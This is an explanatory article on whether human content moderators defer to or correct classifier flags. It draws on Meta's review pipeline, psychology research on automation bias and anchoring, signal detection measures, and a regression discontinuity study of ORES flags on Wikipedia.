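# Whether human moderators correct or defer to automated classifier flags

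## What does a moderator see when a classifier flags a post?

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules, and removing or limiting those posts. Large platforms divide this work between people and classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. When the estimate is high enough, the classifier flags the post, and a human reviewer often makes the final decision. The reviewer may be an employee, a contractor or, on Reddit, a volunteer. Platforms and regulators rely on reviewers to catch the classifier's mistakes, but a reviewer who sees the classifier's answer before judging the post may accept it even when it is wrong.

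In *Platforms on the hook*, a study of the European rules on human involvement in moderation, Vargas Penagos (2025) separates systems in which people decide with a machine's help from "quasi-automation", in which they mostly rubber-stamp its output. The difference matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the article even where a person formally decides, if the machine's output plays a determining role. Vargas Penagos argues that the article covers content moderation, in which case a reviewer who approves every flag may not count as human involvement.

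### From upload to decision

A hypothetical comment under a television trailer reads, "If you spoil the ending I will kill you." Nobody is in danger, but the comment is worded as a threat. Soon after it goes up, a classifier trained to detect threats gives it a score of 0.78, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

The score alone does not determine what happens to a post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate programs at Facebook and Instagram. One makes the prediction, and the other chooses an action, which may be to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team. The second program needs thresholds, which are scores above which it acts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the platform removes anything above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to people. A post at 0.97 then comes down and a post at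 0.40 stays up, without anyone looking at either. The joke about the ending, at 0.78, goes to a reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same division, in which the systems may remove a post when there is near certainty and prioritise it for review when there is less.

Posts can reach these outcomes in other ways. If a new post closely matches one that Meta already treats as a violation, the software acts on the new post directly. Users can also report posts. Meta says that these reports once took up the vast majority of its reviewers' time, much of it spent on trivial or plainly innocent posts, and that software now settles some reports without a reviewer.

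Meta ranks queued posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break a rule, so a mild joke that few people have seen may wait a long time. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer works through an assigned queue, and posts that depend on context, such as possible bullying, go to people who know the language and the subject. The reviewer leaves the post up, takes it down, or passes it to specialists.

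Meta uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology, which makes deference more harmful than it looks. If the reviewer removes the joke only because the classifier flagged it, the classifier's error becomes training data with a human's label.

In May 2023 a politician told Pakistan's parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where people shared it around 20,000 times. According to Vargas Penagos, Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence, and two reviewers reached opposite conclusions about it. Policy specialists then found no violation, and the Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that rules on some of Meta's decisions, agreed with them. If the same model produced the same output each time it processed the video, the 45 flags count as only one piece of evidence.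 One of the two reviewers did find a violation, in line with the flags and contrary to the final ruling, but nothing in the record shows whether the flags influenced that decision.

### The forms a suggestion can take

A suggestion, in the sense used here, is any machine output that a reviewer sees before deciding. It can be very slight or almost a finished decision. For the joke about the ending, the possibilities look like this:

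| Form | What appears on the screen | What the reviewer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in a queue | The comment, unmarked, among other flagged posts | Something picked this post out |
| Coloured flag | A red mark beside the comment | The score passed a threshold |
| Score | "0.78" | How high the classifier's estimate was |
| Suggested verdict | "Violation: threat" | Which answer the machine gives, and under which rule |
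| Pre-filled label | A form with "Remove: threat" already selected | The same, and agreeing takes no further work |
| Highlighted text | "I will kill you" in yellow | Which words to look at |
| Explanation | "The author states an intent to kill the reader" | A reason, which may be a bad one |

Platforms can combine these, and even the first is informative. A moderator who has learned that six in ten posts in the queue are violations has good reason to expect the next one to be a violation. No interface can remove that expectation while the queue holds only flagged posts, but a platform could weaken it by mixing in posts that no classifier flagged.

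Unlike a suggested verdict, a pre-filled label stands unless the reviewer opens a menu and chooses another, so a label left unchanged out of haste or fatigue counts as agreement. Highlighting can also mislead reviewers. In the example, it draws attention to "I will kill you" and away from "spoil the ending", the words that make the comment a joke.

Little is public about what commercial reviewers see. The tools Meta lists for its reviewers include a standard layout for each type of content, tooltips with definitions, and a highlighter for slurs and the names of dangerous organisations that varies by region. The highlighter may only need a word list, but it still acts as a suggestion. Meta also gives reviewers background on some slurs, since a word that is hateful from one speaker can be self-empowering from another. This background can lead a reviewer to reject a flag as easily as to uphold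 it. It is hard to establish from outside whether Meta's reviewers also see scores or suggested verdicts, and the evidence on those comes largely from screens that researchers built for experiments.

### Which errors review can catch

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier performs. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. Suppose users upload 10,000 posts, of which 200 break a rule, and the classifier flags 250. Of the flagged posts, 150 break a rule and 100 don't. Precision is 150 out of 250, or 60%, and recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The other 50 violations are among the 9,750 unflagged posts.

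Now give the 250 flagged posts to a reviewer who never errs. The reviewer clears the 100 innocent posts and removes the rest, so every removal is correct. Recall is still 75%, because the 50 missed violations never reached the screen. A more sceptical reviewer, who clears the 100 wrong flags but also lets 50 of the real violations go, brings recall down to 50%. In general

final recall = classifier's recall × share of correct flags that reviewers uphold,

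and since that share cannot exceed one, people who see only flagged posts can lower recall but never raise it. Their one possible contribution is to undo wrong flags. A reviewer who defers completely does not make even that one.

Automatic removal further reduces the reviewer's contribution. The platform removes posts that score above the upper threshold without sending them to a reviewer, and it learns of a wrong removal only if the user appeals.

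To find violations the classifier missed, a platform needs user reports or samples drawn from everything on the site. Meta has reviewers label such samples to estimate prevalence, roughly the share of what people view that breaks a rule. These labels can also change with reviewers' training and workflow. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%, and attributed the apparent rise to such changes.

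Meta has also begun to publish a precision figure, starting with its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It measures the percentage of all removals that were correct, not the accuracy of flags. Social Media Today quotes the results as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, with less than 0.1% of hundreds of billions of pieces of content removed by mistake. The number of mistaken removals could still be large, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Social Media Today also rightly objects that a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes. A platform can usually raise its precision by raising its thresholds, but this lowers recall, so a precision figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier is better or the threshold is just higher.

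### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Psychology gives reasons to expect reviewers to defer to a flag and reasons to expect the opposite. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on automated aids such as those in aircraft cockpits. Anchoring is the tendency for a first value or label to influence a later judgment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median guess of 25% for the share of United Nations members that were African, while people who saw it stop at 65 gave a median guess of 45%. Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in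 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

None of this early work concerned moderators, but its predictions for them are fairly clear. Automation bias leads a reviewer to remove the joke about the ending, because they give the flag more weight than the words. If flagged and unflagged posts share a queue, the same bias can lead a reviewer to approve a real threat because it has no flag. Algorithm aversion instead leads reviewers to reject correct flags. A reviewer who has cleared a dozen flagged jokes in a morning stops taking flags seriously and leaves up the thirteenth flagged post, which is a real threat.

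Anchoring usually pushes in the same direction as automation bias, but it does not depend on trust. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel had no authority, yet it shifted people's estimates. A warning that the classifier is unreliable might therefore eliminate a reviewer's automation bias without affecting anchoring. It might also go too far and make the reviewer averse to the classifier.

One team, or one person on different days, can both follow flags too readily and dismiss them too readily, and a single accuracy figure will not separate the two errors. Two teams can make the same number of mistakes but harm different people. Following flags too readily harms users whose innocent posts are removed, while dismissing them too readily harms the targets of threats that stay up.

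### Why the question matters in late 2026

Both Meta and TikTok are cutting back on reviewers. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that large language models had already taken over half of human review requests. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

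*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports TikTok job losses in Asia and Europe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at the two companies affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. TikTok had announced hundreds more layoffs in London in August 2025, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Elton also reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection.

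Even with fewer reviewers, Meta intends to keep people for the most consequential decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. An automated system has usually assessed these cases first, and they are where uncritical human approval does the most harm. Meta may already be falling short of this intention. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that users banned by mistake often could appeal only to more AI. In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited public comment on topics including how AI moderation systems should route posts and escalate them to people.

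Meta defends the change on grounds of accuracy. In a November statement to the Guardian, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), the company said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Employees told the same newspaper that the systems remove posts they should not and miss nuance, especially outside English, and that some "skeleton teams" have two-thirds or half of their former staff. An insider in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says there is too little oversight for such a rapid rollout.

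The two accounts are compatible, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. The 13% reduction is also relative. If reviewers err on 10 posts in 100, the new system errs on 8.7, which is still many wrong decisions across billions of posts. Meta's statement gave no error rate for the reviewers or the new system.

It also didn't specify what the human reviewers in the comparison could see when they made their decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company checks a new system's decisions against those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it, so the standard of correctness is human judgment. The language models also learned from reviewers' past decisions. If ordinary reviewers saw an older classifier's flags when making their decisions, the classifier may have caused some of their mistakes in the comparison.

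## How can deference be told apart from justified agreement?

A reviewer who removes a flagged post may have deferred to the classifier, or may have read the post and reached the same conclusion. The platform's records look identical in both cases. Careful reviewers agree with flags that are right, so a high agreement rate may only mean that the classifier is accurate.

A lower rate of agreement is no easier to interpret. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and whose advice people follow in 66.7% of cases. If people reject exactly the advice that is wrong, all their decisions are correct. If they reject only advice that is right, their accuracy is 33.3%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, raises the same objection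 to two common measures: how often people's decisions match the AI's, and how often people change their minds after seeing its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

### The four outcomes

A reviewer decides correctly by following a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one. Following a wrong suggestion is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

An experiment on used-car prices shows why researchers need all four counts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether asking prices were reasonable. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers. They received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When the screen showed only the AI's verdict, participants followed right advice in 50.8% of all decisions and rejected it in 24.2%. They followed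 wrong advice in 14.1% and rejected it in 10.9%. When the screen also showed explanations and separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The fall could be chance, because wrong advice was rare. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people simply agreed with the AI more often. Because most of the advice was right, doing so would improve accuracy even if nobody got better at spotting errors.

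The four outcomes do not by themselves identify deference, because a reviewer who confirms a wrong flag might have made the same mistake without the flag. Raees and Papangelis describe two ways researchers define overreliance. The older definition counts any final agreement with a wrong suggestion. A newer one, from 2023, counts only cases in which the person first held a different answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the distinction matters. The researchers reanalysed about 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. Most participants were lay people, and none were moderating posts. The researchers simulated a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. When the AI was wrong in these disagreements, the second person still gave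 the same answer as the AI 53% of the time. Neither person had seen the AI's answer, so this agreement could not have been deference. Some cases mislead both people and machines, as the joke about the ending might mislead a hurried reader and a classifier.

### What a study needs

To measure deference, researchers need to know the right answer for each post, what reviewers would have decided without the classifier's suggestion, and how they behaved when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong.

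The reference label, the answer treated as correct, must come from people who have not seen the machine's answer. Mishra and colleagues used three car experts who saw neither the AI's advice nor the sales site's own price rating. Agreement among labellers is not enough. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who saw the same suggestion may agree because it influenced all of them.

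A comparison group that sees no flags shows what moderators would have decided alone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose showing the AI's recommendation on a random selection of cases, then comparing the decisions of people alone, people with the AI, and the AI alone. Random selection is essential because a platform's ordinary records can't separate deference from justified agreement. Flagged posts are more likely to break the rules, so moderators would remove them more often than unflagged ones even if they never looked at the flags.

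Hiding the flags in a moderation queue does not fully remove the classifier's influence, because reviewers can take a post's presence there as a sign that it breaks the rules. If researchers add unflagged posts to the queue, both groups of reviewers need the same mixture, or they will expect different numbers of violations. Researchers should also tell reviewers that some flags are hidden at random, or reviewers may assume that a post without a visible flag is acceptable.

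A cheaper design asks each person for an answer, shows the suggestion, and lets them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of it. This design reveals each person's own judgment directly, but it may also change their behaviour, because people can be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who at first disagreed with the AI kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. Moderators who see a flag together with the post have not committed to an answer, so they may defer more.

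Splitting the results by whether the suggestion was right requires enough wrong suggestions for a precise estimate. If reviewers clear 80% of wrong flags, a sample with 400 wrong flags estimates that share to within about 4 percentage points. A thousand flags from a classifier with 95% precision include only 50 wrong ones, which widens the margin to 11 points. Experimenters often avoid this problem by using an AI that errs in a quarter or more of cases, so their participants see mistakes more often than users of a very accurate classifier would. The participants are also rarely professionals. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

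### How to read a reversal rate

Platforms seldom have all of this information. What they can usually count is the reversal rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject. It depends on three quantities:

R = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

Here p is the classifier's precision, s is the share of true violations that reviewers confirm, and c is the share of wrong flags that they clear. The term p(1 − s) is the share of all flags that reviewers wrongly reverse, and (1 − p)c is the share that they correctly reverse.

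In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flagged posts, 600 are violations. Reviewers who cannot see the flags confirm 90% of the violations (s = 0.9) and clear 80% of the innocent posts (c = 0.8). They therefore reverse 380 flags, clearing 60 violations and 320 innocent posts. They make 140 errors by clearing those 60 violations and removing 80 innocent posts.

Now suppose the same reviewers see the flags and, on a random quarter of the posts, repeat the classifier's answer without judging, which gives a copying rate of 0.25. They confirm every violation in the copied quarter and 90% of the rest, which raises s to 0.925. They clear no wrong flags in the copied quarter and 80% of the rest, which lowers c to 0.6.

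| Per 1,000 flagged posts | No copying, 60% precision | Copying rate 0.25, 60% precision | No copying, 74% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations confirmed | 540 | 555 | 662 |
| Violations let go | 60 | 45 | 74 |
| Innocent posts removed | 80 | 160 | 53 |
| Innocent posts cleared | 320 | 240 | 211 |
| **Reversals** | **380** | **285** | **285** |
| **Errors** | **140** | **205** | **127** |

Copying the classifier doubles the number of innocent posts that reviewers remove, from 80 to 160. The reviewers would have removed half of those 160 without the flags, so those removals are not due to deference. Of the 250 posts on which they copied the classifier, the reviewers would have decided 95 differently on their own, and only those 95 decisions count as deference. Copying made the outcome worse on 80 of them and prevented a missed violation on the other 15.

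The last column of the table describes reviewers who never copy but work with a better classifier, whose precision is about 74%. They reverse 28.5% of flags, the same share as the copying reviewers, but make 127 errors instead of 205. A platform that sees its reversal rate fall from 38% to 28.5% can't tell from that figure whether its classifier has improved or its reviewers have stopped checking. It would have to measure precision separately, using labels from people who had not seen the flags.

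### Weaker judgment or a lower bar

Reviewers who copy the classifier could be making more errors because they are worse at telling violations from innocent posts, or because they have become more willing to answer "violation". Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, measures the two separately.

The theory assumes that each post gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. Violations look worse on average than innocent posts, but the two groups overlap because jokes and threats can sound alike. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard version, in which both groups form bell curves of equal width and d′ is measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer cannot tell violations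 from innocent posts. The criterion is how bad a post must look before the reviewer calls it a violation. A criterion of 0 lies halfway between the two averages, and a negative one means the reviewer leans towards calling posts violations.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of violations that the reviewer calls violations (s in the example). F is the share of innocent posts that the reviewer calls violations (1 − c). Z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 20% becomes −0.84.

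For the reviewers who cannot see the flags, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and the criterion is −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. The copying reviewers have a hit rate (H) of 0.925 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.4, so their d′ is 1.69 and their criterion is −0.59. By these measures, copying made them worse at telling the posts apart and more inclined to answer "violation".

Most of the increase in errors, from 140 to 205, comes from the loss of sensitivity. If the reviewers had kept their d′ of 2.12 and only moved their criterion to −0.59, they would have made about 157 errors. Sensitivity fell because the reviewers copy the classifier on a quarter of the posts, not because they lost skill. They judge the other three quarters as well as before. More training in recognising threats would do little about the copied posts.

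Real reviewers may read every post but demand less evidence when they see a flag, rather than copy the flag outright. That would shift the criterion without changing d′. Benk and Miller found roughly this pattern among 290 participants recruited online in the UK, who judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of them received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Compared with a group that had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower for people who also saw an explanation. The researchers detected no difference in d′ or overall accuracy, so an evaluation that looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. However, word puzzles are a poor guide to how far a flag would shift a moderator's criterion.

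### When following the classifier is rational

A reviewer can apply a lower criterion to flagged posts without being biased, because a flag is evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy for a person working with an alarm is to use two criteria, a laxer one when the alarm has sounded and a stricter one when it has not.

The size of the justified shift depends on how common violations are. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal criterion is

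ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of violations among the posts under review. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, 2% of all posts broke a rule, but 60% of the flagged ones did. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 should therefore use a criterion of about +1.83 for posts drawn at random and −0.19 for flagged posts. The reviewers who could not see the flags, at −0.22, were almost exactly where they should be for such a queue. The copying reviewers' −0.59 would make sense only if the platform considered a missed violation roughly twice as bad as a wrong removal.

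A similar calculation shows when reviewers should overrule their own judgment. In the example, reviewers who judge for themselves disagree with 380 flags and are right about 320 of them, so they should trust themselves. With a more precise classifier, a larger share of their disagreements would be mistakes. Approving every flag produces fewer errors than independent judgment when p(1 − s) is greater than (1 − p)c, meaning harmful reversals outnumber useful ones. For these reviewers, that happens once precision passes 89%. At 95% precision, they would make 105 errors per 1,000 flagged posts by judging for themselves and 50 by approving every flag. All 50 would be wrong removals, compared with 10 of the 105, so a platform that considers wrong removals much worse than missed violations would still want independent judgment.

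*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance by comparison with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. The measure covers only cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. People overrely if they side with the AI in these cases more often than the rational decision-maker would. By this standard, someone who follows a flag that was 95% likely to be right has not overrelied, even if the flag turns out to be wrong.

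Guo and colleagues also separate the loss from siding with the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases. The copying reviewers side with the flag in 95 of their 380 disagreements, or 25%, while reviewers who knew which flags were right would do so in only 60, or 16%. The copying reviewers therefore side with the flag too often, and because they choose the posts at random, they mostly do so in the wrong cases. Copying less often would reduce the first loss, but reducing the second requires some way to tell which flags to trust.

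Whether people should follow an AI's judgment can vary within a single task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people working without help. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people.

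Jain and colleagues add that overreliance often reflects a reasonable trade-off between effort and benefit. A reviewer with a long queue saves time by approving a flag that is probably right. This can be rational for the reviewer but bad for the system, because a mistake harms the user whose post is removed.

### When people dispute the right answer

All these measures require knowing which posts break the rules. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that overreliance is harder to detect without a clear benchmark for correct answers. Moderation often lacks such a benchmark. When two Meta reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the speech in Pakistan's parliament, policy specialists and the Oversight Board had to settle the matter. A study that used the decision of the reviewer who found a violation as its reference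 label would have counted the flags as correct.

Scoring rules can also create errors. Jain and colleagues let people rate a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source, but counted every answer except "accurate" as "inaccurate" when they calculated accuracy. They also always marked "can't confidently assess" as wrong. This works for producing a single score, but it treats admitting doubt as a mistake. A similar rule in moderation could mark a reviewer wrong for sending a borderline threat to a specialist.

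Suppose the reference labels in the 1,000-post example are wrong for a random 10% of posts. Then 60 real violations are labelled "innocent", along with 360 posts that really are innocent. A perfect reviewer would confirm the flags on those 60 violations and so appear to have followed 14% of the wrong flags (60 of 420). A comparison group helps because the wrong labels affect both groups. The copying reviewers would appear to agree with 47.5% of the wrong flags and the reviewers without flags with 30%, a gap of 17.5 percentage points when the true gap is 20. Random label errors therefore reduce the measured deference, but most of it is still detected.

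Labels that are biased towards the classifier do more damage. If a platform took its reference labels from one of the copying reviewers, 715 of the 1,000 flags would count as correct, and the classifier's precision would appear to be 71.5% instead of 60%. The labels would mark 160 wrong flags as correct, and a later reviewer who followed any of them would get credit for a correct decision.

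## Does a flag by itself change what moderators remove?

On Wikipedia, two edits of almost the same quality can fall on opposite sides of a flagging threshold, so only one gets a coloured mark. This creates an unplanned comparison between similar edits with and without a flag.

Ordinary volunteer editors do most of the moderation on Wikipedia by undoing one another's bad edits. Restoring a page to an earlier version is called a revert. Volunteers can follow the newest edits on the Recent Changes page, where a tool called RCFilters marks suspect edits with coloured circles and highlights. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The colours are based on scores from ORES, a service that estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging. Damage includes honest mistakes by newcomers as well as vandalism, so it is a broader category than a rule violation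 on a social network.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured the effect of these flags in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They studied real moderators doing their usual work, which is rare in this field. Unlike Meta's contractors, though, these moderators chose which edits to look at.

### How a threshold becomes an experiment

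An edit that scores exactly at the threshold is not special. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, explain that the engineers pick thresholds to suit the people who patrol for bad edits. One threshold they give for English Wikipedia, a score of 0.32, catches 75% of damaging edits and spares patrollers from reviewing 89% of all edits, but only 23% of the edits above it are damaging. For the stronger flags, the engineers put more weight on precision. They normally aim for 60% at "likely bad" and 90% at "very likely bad", according to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software. The thresholds vary between language editions and can move when the engineers update a model.

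Suppose the orange threshold is 0.600. An edit that scores 0.601 gets an orange flag and one that scores 0.599 does not, although their scores are nearly the same. If moderators revert edits just above the threshold much more often than edits just below it, the flag is the likely cause.

The method is called a regression discontinuity design. TeBlunthuis and colleagues first took only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Even in this narrow band, edits with higher scores are somewhat worse on average, and moderators would revert more of them with or without flags. The researchers therefore fitted one line relating the score to reverts below the threshold and another above it. The effect of the flag is the gap between the two lines at the threshold itself. In simplified notation, their model is

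log-odds of a revert = a + b·d + τ·F + k·d·F

where d is the edit's score minus the threshold, and F is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 for an unflagged one. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a revert divided by the chance of no revert. The constant a differs between language editions, b is the slope below the threshold, and k is the change in slope above it. At the threshold d is zero, so the two sides differ only by τ. Raising e to the power τ gives the factor by which the flag multiplies the odds of a revert.

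This works only if editors can't steer their edits to just below the threshold and nothing else changes there. The first condition is plausible, since few vandals would tune their edits that precisely. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, checked part of the second in their follow-up study by comparing edits on either side of the thresholds on five features, including edit length and number of external links. They found no detectable jump in any of them.

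### How much the flags changed

TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted an edit as reverted if somebody other than its author undid it within 48 hours. They left out edits made by bots. The modelled figures for English Wikipedia show a jump at all three thresholds:

| Flag | Reverted, just below the threshold | Reverted, just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | 25% | 47% |
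| Very likely damaging (red) | 73% | 80% |

At the orange threshold, the flag nearly doubled the chance that an edit was reverted. The red flag had the smallest effect, partly because moderators already removed most of the edits that scored just below its threshold.

Bots make the red result less reliable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues know of bots on some language editions that automatically revert edits above the "very likely damaging" threshold. Such a bot would produce a jump in reverts even if no moderator saw a red mark. Halfaker and Geiger describe PatruBOT, a bot on Spanish Wikipedia that used ORES scores. Its developer had set the threshold so low that it reverted many good edits, until volunteers audited its work and an administrator blocked it. A successor, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher threshold.

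The jumps also don't show how many more edits moderators revert than they would on a Wikipedia without flags. Moderators have limited time, so if they spend it on flagged edits, edits just below the threshold may survive more often than they would without flags. Part of the 22-point gap at the orange threshold could therefore come from moderators reverting fewer unflagged edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare revert rates before and after the introduction of ORES, but the rates varied too much over time to measure a change.

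### Attention and judgment

A flag can lead to a revert in two ways. It can bring an edit to the attention of someone who would otherwise have missed it, or it can sway the judgment of someone already looking at it. In a blog post about *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis notes that edits just above a threshold are more visible and also appear more likely to be damaging. Only the effect on judgment can be deference, because a moderator who notices an edit because of its flag, reads it and finds vandalism has neither corrected the classifier nor deferred to it.

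The chance of a revert is the chance that someone examines the edit, multiplied by the chance that they revert it once they have examined it. With invented figures for what moderators examine, two very different stories fit the orange threshold equally well:

| Per 1,000 edits near the orange threshold | Examined | Share of those reverted | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a flag | 500 | 50% | 250 |
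| With a flag, if it affects only attention | 940 | 50% | 470 |
| With a flag, if it affects only judgment | 500 | 94% | 470 |

The edit histories that the researchers analysed record reverts but not when someone examined an edit and left it alone, so they cannot show which explanation is true. Some moderators may also use RCFilters to hide unflagged edits, in which case they never see edits just below the threshold.

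To separate a flag's effect on attention from its effect on judgment, researchers would need to know which edits each moderator opened. Alternatively, they could show or hide the flag at random after a moderator opened an edit. Every moderator in that experiment would already be paying attention to the edit, so any difference in removals would come from judgment.

This matters when applying the results to commercial platforms, where a contractor with an assigned queue has to decide on every post in it. A flag there can't determine whether the contractor looks at a post. It can only affect the contractor's judgment, either by lowering the criterion for removal or by being copied. That effect could account for anywhere from none to all of the 22 points.

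### Did moderators revert the wrong edits?

Moderators who simply copied the flags would make more wrong reverts. To look for this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often someone other than the edit's author or the person who reverted it undid a revert. They call the undone reverts controversial.

Among reverts of edits by people without an account, the share that a third editor undid fell slightly at the two higher thresholds. In the model for English Wikipedia, it fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at "likely damaging" and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". The researchers detected no clear change at "maybe damaging", or at any threshold for registered editors without a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile).

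The share of reverts that third editors undo falls slightly when edits are flagged, whereas it should have risen if moderators were copying the flag. The modelled figures for unregistered editors imply that moderators revert 335 of 1,000 unflagged edits near the orange threshold, and third editors undo 10 of those reverts. Of 1,000 flagged edits, moderators revert 502 and third editors undo 14 of those reverts. The flag adds 167 reverts, and third editors undo about 4 of them, a slightly lower share than for the reverts that would happen anyway.

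If, for illustration, half of these edits are damaging and third editors undo one in five wrong reverts, the 335 reverts without flags would include about 52 mistakes. If moderators had chosen the 167 extra edits only because of their flags, about 112 of the extra reverts would be wrong, and third editors would undo about 6.5% of all reverts. The modelled figure is 2.8%, so moderators seem to have read the edits before making most of the extra reverts.

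That conclusion assumes that third editors are as likely to undo a wrong revert when the edit had a flag as when it didn't. They may be less likely to, because they can see the same orange mark beside the original edit and may assume that the revert was right. That would again bias the reference labels. In the illustration, blind copying would be consistent with the 2.8% if third editors undid only one in twelve wrong reverts of flagged edits, instead of one in five. Such a large drop seems unlikely, but a smaller one could hide some copying.

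Counting undone reverts also seems to miss most mistaken reverts. On some language editions, virtually every edit above the red threshold gets reverted. Even if the red flags there meet the usual target of 90% precision, about a tenth of those reverts must be wrong, and engineers sometimes accepted lower precision, including 75% in one case discussed on Wikimedia Phabricator. Yet across all 23 editions, third editors undid only 3.7% of reverts near the red threshold, 3.0% near the orange and 3.8% near the yellow. A good measure of error might vary more, since far more of the edits near the yellow threshold are harmless, although moderators are also much more selective about what they revert there.

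Some reverts that are later undone weren't mistakes, because Wikipedians disagree about content as well as about damage. And a newcomer's good edit to an obscure article can stay reverted because no third person visits the page.

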